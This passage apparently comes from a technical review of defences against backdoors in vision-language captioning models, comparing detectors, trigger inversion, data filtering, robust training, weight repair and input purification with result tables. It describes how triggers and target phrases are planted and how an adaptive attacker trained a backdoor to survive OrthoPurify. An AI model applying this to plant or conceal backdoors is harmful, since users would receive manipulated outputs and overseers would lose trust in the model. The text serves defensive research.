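| "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" inserted | 8 | 18 | 0.56 |
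| A fixed sentence replaces both captions | All | – | 0.00 |

A longer phrase is easier to detect than a single word, which barely changes the score. Two clean captions of similar scenes could easily share more words than the pair with "banana".

Another detector in the same comparison, ToT, keeps the picture but replaces the words of the question with random ones, then checks whether the answer stays the same. With a triggered picture, a backdoored model ignores the question, so the two answers agree. The test makes sense for VQA, but it may cause false alarms in captioning, because a clean captioner might describe the picture whatever the prompt contains.

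These methods also add computation to every caption. A VLM with STRIP-P generates six texts instead of one. Gao and colleagues' classifier needed only about 6 milliseconds to process ten blended traffic signs, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction, but a classifier doesn't have to generate a sentence for each blend.

### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed their filter for text classifiers whose trigger is an odd word in the input, such as "cf" in a film review. For captioners, the attacker's text is in the output, so the defender applies the same test to the caption. For a sentence $s$, the score of word $i$ is

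$$F_i = \text{PPL}(s) - \text{PPL}(s \text{ without word } i).$$

A large positive score means that removing the word makes the sentence much more natural. The table gives a worked example for the caption "a dog banana runs on grass". All the perplexities are invented, including the 300 for the whole caption.

| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | $F_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 340 | −40 |
| dog | 310 | −10 |
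| banana | 70 | 230 |
| runs | 330 | −30 |
| on | 360 | −60 |
| grass | 345 | −45 |

If the filter deletes words that score above 100, it removes only "banana".

A phrase is harder to remove because its words make one another more predictable. Suppose the caption "two children i have successfully attacked this model lol play in a fountain" has a perplexity of 420. Deleting "lol" might lower it to 350, so "lol" would score 70. Deleting "have" might raise it to 450, because "i successfully attacked" is less natural than "i have successfully attacked". No single word scores 100, although the caption would be far more natural without the whole phrase.

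Results from text classifiers fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues tested the filter on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The filter lowered the ASR by 62 percentage points when the trigger was a rare word, but by only 24 when it was a complete sentence.

Tran and Nguyen's version, ONION-R, removes the highest-scoring word, recalculates the other scores and repeats. It stops when the perplexity is 100 or less, or when the remaining scores are all positive or all negative, which they regard as typical of a normal sentence. It then deletes everything between the first and last words it removed. In the example, it might remove "lol", "i" and "successfully" before it stops. It would then delete the rest of the phrase and leave "two children play in a fountain".

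With this filter, TrojVLM's ASR fell from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%, but the paper doesn't specify how it measured success in this test. If it searched for the exact phrase, deleting one word would make the attack count as a failure, even if the user still read "i have successfully attacked this model". The filter probably does more than delete single words, since the printed examples show it removing whole sentences. Scoring the filtered captions against human ones would show how much of the original description the filter recovers.

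### What happens to clean captions

Tran and Nguyen report no false-positive rate for either detector and don't measure how the filter affects clean captions. Without these figures, the drop in ASR is hard to interpret, since a filter that deleted every caption would reduce the ASR to zero.

The original ONION experiments give some idea of the risk. On clean film reviews, the filter deleted an average of 0.63 words per review and left 71.2% untouched. Across all tests, the classifiers lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. In one review, the filter removed the trigger "mn" and also the ordinary word "screen", with almost no effect on the result.

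Such mistakes matter more in a caption because the user reads the text itself. Most of the normal words that ONION deleted were rare, and rare words often carry the most information in a caption. If the filter removed "trombone" from "a man plays a trombone", the caption would no longer name the instrument.

ONION-R could do more damage because it also deletes the words between suspicious ones. If it flagged both instruments in "a trombone player in a red coat next to an accordion", it would delete everything from "trombone" to "accordion" and leave only "a". Its rule about positive and negative scores also seems doubtful for ordinary captions, because deleting a rare noun can make a sentence more predictable, while deleting "a" makes it less predictable.

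Both detectors fail when the malicious text reads naturally and varies with the picture. When tested on such text, ONION-R removed no words, so its perplexity limit of 100 may also leave most clean captions intact. This result is the only hint of how it affects them.

The available false-positive rates come from other detectors and, mostly, other tasks. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. In a refusal task, the detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. In a task that matched images with texts, it flagged 92.4% of the attacks and 9.93% of clean inputs.

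The detector in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* compares the model's attention to the picture with its attention to the text. As the threshold rose, false alarms fell and the detection rate stayed close to 100%. The defender needs access to the model's internals to use this detector, whereas the language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues used needs only the captions.

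Measuring false alarms for STRIP-P and ONION-R would be easy because it requires no triggered pictures. A researcher could caption 1,000 clean photographs, count how many each detector flags, and compare the captions' CIDEr scores before and after filtering. For STRIP-P, setting the boundary from the ranked scores would be safer than assuming a normal distribution. Perplexity is probably skewed, because it can't fall below 1 but can be very high for an odd caption.

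### The same captions score 20% and 100%

A filter's measured effect depends on how attack success is tested. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* searches the output for the target phrase, ignoring capitalization. This test is reasonable when the attacker wants one particular phrase, but it can't score an attack whose target output has no fixed wording.

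Tran and Nguyen used two other tests for such outputs. One calculates an attack success rate (ASR) from BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the generated words with that of a reference text. The other, LAVE, uses a language model to judge whether the output does what the attacker wanted. On Flickr8k, captions from their own attack scored 20.42% on the BERTScore test and 100% on LAVE.

Neither number is enough to tell how well the attack worked. The 20.42% may be too low, because many successful outputs could differ a lot from the single reference and be counted as failures. The paper also doesn't say how similar an output must be to the reference to count as a success. The judge gave all five attacks in the comparison 100% on Flickr8k, so its scores there can't show which one follows the attacker's aim most closely.

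The same paper reports an ASR for TrojVLM of 98.2% in the filter test and 12.34% in the comparison on Flickr8k. Both tests use TrojVLM's training method, but for the comparison Tran and Nguyen adapted it to a target without a fixed phrase and measured success by similarity to a reference. The lower figure therefore does not necessarily mean that TrojVLM failed to reproduce.

### Searching for the target when there is no list

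The detectors above check individual pictures or captions. Trigger inversion checks the model itself, before anyone uses it, by trying to reconstruct the trigger. In the classifier version, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, take each label in turn and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every picture. They write a picture with a candidate trigger as

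$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ contains the pattern's colours and $m$ determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces.

Making a clean digit classifier label every picture "7" should require a fairly large change to the pictures. With a backdoor, a much smaller change is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "7" needed a pattern of only nine pixels while each of the other nine labels needed 60 to 100. The defender would suspect a backdoor with "7" as its target. The method needs one search per label and a comparison between labels, so it doesn't work for captions.

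TIJO extended trigger inversion to multimodal models but still needed the list of answers. Sur and colleagues replaced the search over pixels because the object detector might not draw a box around a candidate patch. Forcing it to draw one didn't help, because the detector didn't reliably preserve the patch's features and the search had no useful signal.

Searching the object detector's output instead worked best when the pattern was added to all 36 image regions. Adding it to only one region lowered the AUC on dual-key models from 0.92 to 0.72. A recovered trigger's success rate was a poor sign of a backdoor, with an AUC of 0.53. The lowest loss the search could reach for the target answer was a more useful sign.

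Many newer VLMs have no separate object detector, so a defender with the weights can adjust the pixels directly but still needs to know what text to aim for. For CLIP-type encoders, *InverTune* (2025) first identifies a target text and then searches for a matching visual trigger, though this checks the encoder, not a captioner's output.

Researchers studying text-only language models also faced the problem of not knowing the attacker's target text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists this as one reason older inversion methods don't carry over. It describes a scanner, BAIT, that searches for the target text without recovering the trigger.

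For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, starts its response with that token, and checks how the model continues. After most tokens, the continuations vary with the prompt. If the token is the first one in the attacker's text, a backdoored model tends to complete that text for every prompt, even without the trigger.

This can work partly because training on the poisoned examples raises the probability of each target token given the trigger *and* the target tokens before it. Once the defender supplies the first target token, the model may therefore continue the memorised text. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT has to check 32,000 starting tokens, compared with about $10^{45}$ possible texts of ten tokens.

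*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's results on 153 language models with six types of attack. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the earlier methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes a test in which the target texts had 5 to 20 words. A model counted as backdoored if its BAIT score exceeded 0.9.

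These results come from text-only language models, but the method could also detect some captioning backdoors. A tester could show a captioner 20 clean photographs and start each caption with "i". A model with the TrojVLM backdoor might continue with "have successfully attacked this model, lol" every time. *HalluProbe* looks for backdoors in VLMs through a related side effect, the words that the model hallucinates.

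I expect BAIT to miss several other attacks in its current form. A one-word target such as "banana" has no continuation to check, and a model that swaps the subject and object has no fixed target text. BadVision changes only the vision encoder, so the language model never memorises a target. Given clean photographs, the language model would continue the caption much as an unmodified model would.

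A search can also find associations that nobody planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" and would look like a trigger if the defender didn't exclude it. Similarly, a search for a patch that makes a captioner write "banana" may produce a picture of a banana, which should make a clean captioner write "banana" too.

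## Removing a backdoor from a model that writes text

A defender can clean the training data, repair the finished weights, or alter each picture before the model describes it. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can inspect that data, whereas someone who downloads a finished captioner usually has only the weights.

### Filtering the training data

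Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, designed a filter called BYE for companies of the first kind. It needs no clean examples. The company fine-tunes a VLM on the suspect data, shows it every training picture again, and records how the model spreads its attention over the picture as it generates the first token of its response.

A small trigger draws the model's attention to itself, and BYE uses entropy to measure how concentrated the attention is. If LLaVA-1.5 attends equally to a picture's 576 vectors, the entropy is $\ln 576 \approx 6.4$. If one vector gets 90% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.0. BYE averages the entropy over the layers where the pictures fall into two clearly separate groups, then discards the low-entropy group. The company fine-tunes the original model again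 on the remaining data.

Rong and colleagues put a black square in 10% of 10,000 Flickr30k training pictures. The filter caught 80.3% of the poisoned examples with LLaVA-1.5 and 82.0% with InternVL2.5, another VLM. The attack success rate fell from 82.8% to 1.4% on LLaVA and from 76.6% to 12.4% on InternVL, while CIDEr fell by less than 1.5 points on both models.

Nearly 200 poisoned pictures (about 2% of the data) therefore remained in each training set, and LLaVA learned almost nothing from them. Other triggers need less poisoned data. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, a patch in a fixed corner worked with 30 poisoned examples out of 3,000 (1%), so a filter that misses a fifth of the poisoned examples might not stop it.

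The filter would probably also work poorly against the Blended trigger, which spread out the model's attention in *BackdoorVLM*'s heat maps. Rong and colleagues varied the position, texture and number of the patches, but all their triggers were local. A later filter, *TCAP*, is meant to cover more kinds of trigger by examining how the model divides its attention between the system instructions, the picture and the user's question.

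A defender can also replace the poisoned answers instead of discarding the examples. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by diffusion instead of word by word. The defender hides the parts of each picture that most influence the output, has the backdoored model answer again, and retrains it on the new answers. With 45% of the vectors that represent a picture hidden, the models kept about 90% of their score on a general benchmark, so most of the replacement answers should be usable.

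### Training on poisoned data without learning the backdoor

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, keep the poisoned examples and change the training. Their method, RobustIT, slightly recolours or mirrors each picture and penalises the connector if its output changes. For a picture $x$, its altered copy $A(x)$ and the connector $H$, the penalty is

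$$\|H(x) - H(A(x))\|^2.$$

A similar term covers small changes to the prompt. The idea is that a dog is still a dog after these changes, but a trigger may no longer match the pattern the model is learning. RobustIT also switches off the connector channels that respond most strongly.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, seven attacks on a VLM called Otter had attack success rates (ASRs) from 13.9% to 99.0% on Flickr30k after ordinary training. RobustIT reduced all of them to 3.4% or less. The BadNets patch had an ASR of only 13.9% after ordinary training, so its fall to zero is weak evidence that RobustIT works.

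On clean data, RobustIT raised the CIDEr caption score from 36.1 to 54.1. On data with 1% poison, it scored between 35.4 and 41.3. Xun and colleagues say RobustIT preserves caption quality, since ordinary training on the same poisoned data scored slightly lower, but that comparison doesn't explain why so little poison removed most of the gain.

It's also unclear whether the method finds suspicious channels. In one test, switching off channels was enough to cut the ASR from 81.9% to 8.0%. The same results appear in another table for a setting where the published formula never updates its estimate of channel activity. If the formula is right, the method switched off a fixed set of channels regardless of how they responded, and the backdoor may have weakened just because the model had fewer channels.

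### How to find a hijacked direction

Someone who has only a finished model can try OrthoPurify, the method introduced in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. It compares the suspect connector with the public version from before fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, the update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{bd}} - W_{\text{pre}},$$

where $W_{\text{bd}}$ contains the suspect weights and $W_{\text{pre}}$ the original ones. A singular value decomposition splits this update into directions and ranks them by size. Each direction is a pattern in the matrix's input, and its size measures how much fine-tuning changed the response to that pattern.

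Clean and poisoned training produced updates of nearly the same size, and most of their main directions agreed to within 30°. But in all six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, one of the poisoned update's five main directions was more than 70° away from the clean ones. The team calls this direction *hijacked* because the backdoor seems to take over a direction that training would otherwise have used for the task.

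For example, suppose clean training mainly uses the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, while poisoned training uses $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.2,0.98)$. Both use $(1,0,0)$. The smallest angle between $(0,0.2,0.98)$ and any mixture of the clean directions is about 78° (a cosine of 0.2), which makes $(0,0.2,0.98)$ suspicious.

The defender has no clean fine-tuned model to compare with, so OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by training the original connector for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is too little training to adapt the model fully, but the main directions settle long before the weights do. After two steps, the hijacked directions found with the substitute had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model.

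OrthoPurify takes the ten largest directions from each update and flags any in the suspect update that are more than 50° from the clean ones. With the flagged directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W D D^{\top}.$$

The columns of $D$ are orthonormal, so $W_{\text{pur}}D = W_{\text{pre}}D$. This means $W_{\text{pur}}$ maps each hijacked direction to the same output as before fine-tuning. For inputs orthogonal to all of those directions, its output is the same as in the backdoored model.

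The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card, but it needs the original weights, which a buyer can't get if the seller trained a new connector and never published its initial weights.

### What the repair did to each attack

The team planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B that make them output the phrase "you have been hacked lol". Besides familiar attacks, they used ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each picture. Only TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer. The table gives results before and after the repair, with CIDEr and VQA scores for clean pictures.

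| Attack | LLaVA, COCO ASR (%) | LLaVA, CIDEr | LLaVA, VQA score | Qwen, COCO ASR (%) | Qwen, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.4 → 0 | 121.5 → 125.9 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 99.8 → 0 | 70.9 → 71.6 |
| Blended | 97.9 → 0 | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 95.7 → 0 | 67.9 → 70.0 |
| WaNet | 98.6 → 0 | 121.5 → 126.2 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 99.8 → 0 | 68.0 → 69.8 |
| ISSBA | 98.4 → 0 | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 99.4 → 0 | 66.0 → 64.9 |
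| TrojVLM | 100 → 0 | 107.7 → 130.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 100 → 0 | 79.2 → 74.1 |
| VLOOD | 81.6 → 0 | 117.4 → 121.8 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 99.8 → 0 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

The ASR also fell to zero on VQA for both models. Each test used 512 pictures, so a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

The higher CIDEr scores don't necessarily mean that OrthoPurify repaired damage from the backdoor. It also raised CIDEr from 125.2 to 133.1 on a LLaVA model fine-tuned without any poison. Undoing part of the fine-tuning apparently helps captions in general, which may account for some of the 22-point gain after TrojVLM. On VQA, however, it lowered a clean LLaVA's score from 71.0 to 66.9, so using it as a routine precaution can make a clean model perform worse.

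OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in every clean model, so a large angle doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. A buyer therefore can't use OrthoPurify to determine whether the seller planted one.

The choice of directions matters. For BadNet on LLaVA, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left an average ASR of 70.7% over five attempts. Removing the directions closest to clean training left an ASR of 83.8% and cut CIDEr to 112.7. Removing them did stop the WaNet and ISSBA attacks, but CIDEr fell by about 11 points in both cases.

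The method also works outside the connector. On a vision encoder backdoored with BadVision, it reduced the ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on clean pictures. The clean examples don't have to match the attacker's data. With examples from Flickr30k, the ASR for BadNet on COCO was still zero, although CIDEr fell from 121.5 to 111.8.

An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train a backdoor to survive it at its standard 50° threshold. The team added a penalty to the attacker's training that kept the update close to the clean directions. At moderate penalties, the ASR was still above 91% after OrthoPurify was applied at 50°. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR back to zero and changed CIDEr by between −8.5 and +5.4 points. But the defender has no triggered pictures, so they can't tell that 50° has failed. A cautious defender could start at 20°, but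 the team tested that threshold only on BadNet captioning with LLaVA.

### Clean fine-tuning and pruning

Several repairs designed for classifiers, including clean fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, can run on a VLM's connector with little change. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, which may serve the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest. Both methods used 1,000 clean examples. These are the ASRs that remained on COCO.

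| Attack | LLaVA, clean fine-tuning (%) | LLaVA, Fine-Pruning (%) | Qwen, clean fine-tuning (%) | Qwen, Fine-Pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.4 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 96.9 |
| Blended | 93.2 | 86.9 | 19.3 | 55.1 |
| WaNet | 96.3 | 52.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| ISSBA | 83.6 | 17.0 | 36.9 | 16.0 |
| TrojVLM | 96.1 | 3.7 | 96.1 | 70.3 |
| VLOOD | 28.3 | 0.8 | 91.0 | 22.7 |

Both methods sometimes work, but a defender couldn't predict when. Fine-Pruning almost eliminated BadNet on LLaVA but barely affected it on Qwen. Clean fine-tuning can also seriously damage the model. In VQA on Qwen, it reduced the Blended ASR to 0.2% but also lowered the score on clean questions from 83.6 to 8.7.

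The LLaVA figures conflict with the much lower ASRs that *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* reports after clean fine-tuning. The effect of clean fine-tuning evidently varies between experiments, perhaps because of differences in the learning rate, the amount of clean training or the strength of the original backdoor.

The team also tried CLP and ANP. ANP looks for neurons that bring out the backdoor when disturbed. On LLaVA, CLP reduced the ASR to between 1.0% and 59.8%, and ANP reduced it to between 8.8% and 86.0%. On Qwen, the ASR stayed at 94% or higher with CLP. ANP did not change the ASR for any of the six attacks, which suggests that its settings did not suit the model. ANP had only 128 clean examples on Qwen, compared with 500 on LLaVA. The results may have been poor because a hijacked direction can be spread over many neurons, so removing a few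 leaves much of it intact.

A repaired model may also be easy to attack again. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR, while the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. These results weren't compared with the effect of poisoning a model that had never had a backdoor.

### Removing the trigger from each picture

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious parts of each picture's representation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It needs access to the model's internals but no clean examples or retraining. It runs the model once and, in each layer, separates the picture's vectors into a group that receives a lot of attention and a group that receives little. From the high-attention vectors across all layers, it selects those in or next to an area that also stands out in the deeper half of the model, where triggers have the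 most effect. It then sets the selected vectors to zero and has the model write a new answer.

On Flickr30k, with a black square as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the target, PurMM reduced the attack success rate from 83.0% to 5.4% on LLaVA and from 85.5% to 27.3% on InternVL. It also lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean pictures from 71.2 to 66.2, because it removes vectors even when there is no trigger.

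The OrthoPurify team ran PurMM on their own backdoored LLaVA models, where it eliminated BadNet but left TrojVLM with an attack success rate of 50.0%. CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, removes high-attention vectors only when its detector flags the image, and it left TrojVLM with a success rate of 11.7%. The team attributes TrojVLM's survival to its inserted phrase disturbing attention less than a replaced answer does. This is plausible, although TrojVLM also uses a different training loss.

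Defences that work on each input slow the model down. The average answer took 1.5 seconds without a defence, 2.2 with CleanSight and 4.7 with PurMM. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, present ToT, the detector that varies the prompt. ToT doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a user could run it on a model available only through a website, but it detects triggered inputs without restoring the caption. *SRD*, by Xu, Liang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to choose perturbations that disrupt backdoors in captioners.

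### Does the true caption come back?

An ASR of zero means only that the model no longer writes the attacker's phrase. It might now describe the triggered picture correctly or write nonsense. OrthoPurify's CIDEr scores don't show which, because they cover only clean pictures. The published examples of repaired captions for triggered pictures are encouraging, but they all use the same photograph of a motorcycle.

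Jiang and colleagues did score the captions of triggered pictures. The table gives their LLaVA results on Flickr30k, including those for three methods that add noise to a picture and reconstruct it with an image generator. The last column is a rough prediction, the clean CIDEr score multiplied by the share of triggered pictures that no longer produce the attacker's sentence.

| Treatment | ASR (%) | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, triggered | Predicted CIDEr, triggered |
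|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 71.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| SampDetox | 62.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| DiffPure | 36.8 | 44.7 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| ZIP | 20.3 | 54.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| PurMM | 5.4 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 62.6 |

The prediction is close in every row. In this experiment, when a triggered picture no longer produces the attacker's sentence, its caption is about as good as that of a clean picture given the same treatment. With PurMM, these captions are nearly of the original quality. DiffPure stops the attack on 63% of triggered pictures, but the treatment itself ruins much of the description.

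This supports using ASR to measure repair when the target replaces the whole caption and the trigger is small. A separate test is needed when the target is a phrase inserted into the caption, because the description may already be good before the repair.

The next table shows the access each defence needs and its captioning results. All CIDEr scores are for clean pictures. Only rows with the same letter are roughly comparable, because the others differ in model, data or attack.

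| Defence | Access needed | Attacks | ASR before → after (%) | CIDEr before → after | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYE, LLaVA | Training data, two training runs | Black square | 82.8 → 1.4 | 71.0 → 70.6 | A |
| PurMM, LLaVA | Model internals for each picture | Black square | 83.0 → 5.4 | 71.2 → 66.2 | A |
| RobustIT, Otter | Control of training | Seven | 13.9–99.0 → 0–3.4 | 20.2–38.9 → 35.4–41.3 | B |
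| Clean fine-tuning, LLaVA | Weights, 1,000 clean examples | Six | 81.6–100 → 28.3–98.4 | 107.7–130.0 → 127.6–137.2 | C |
| Fine-Pruning, LLaVA | Weights, 1,000 clean examples | Six | 81.6–100 → 0.6–86.9 | 107.7–130.0 → 110.1–129.8 | C |
| OrthoPurify, LLaVA | Suspect and original weights, 64 clean examples | Six | 81.6–100 → 0 | 107.7–130.0 → 121.8–131.8 | C |

Even within group A, small differences mean little. The BYE and PurMM studies both ran ZIP on LLaVA and Flickr30k with the same kind of trigger, but BYE measured an ASR of 6.6% and a CIDEr of 36.9, while PurMM measured 20.3% and 54.5.

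### Repairs for a single false word

Nearly all these tests use a fixed target text. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* includes misclassification among its targets, and BadVision doesn't use a preset sentence. The OrthoPurify paper cites TokenSwap, which swaps subject and object, but doesn't test it. It does report training a backdoor with three target texts and removing it completely, but none of those texts depended on the image.

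These defences may work less well against backdoors that change only one detail of a caption. BYE measures attention at the first generated token, and a caption that calls a dog a cat may begin with "A" just as a true one would. PurMM could remove the dog along with the trigger in the attack by Fan and colleagues, who put the trigger in the middle of the dog. OrthoPurify's developers argue that a backdoor must use a shortcut that doesn't depend on the picture's content, but a model that swaps subject and object has to identify both. The model must still recognise the trigger, however, and OrthoPurify might be able to find the direction it uses to do so.

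A test of such a repair should count correct words as well as false ones. Suppose a backdoored model writes "cat" for 85 of 100 triggered pictures of dogs. After the repair, it writes "cat" for 5, "dog" for 60 and only "animal" for 35. The ASR has fallen from 85% to 5%, but if a clean model writes "dog" for 95 of the same pictures, the repair has not fully restored the captions.
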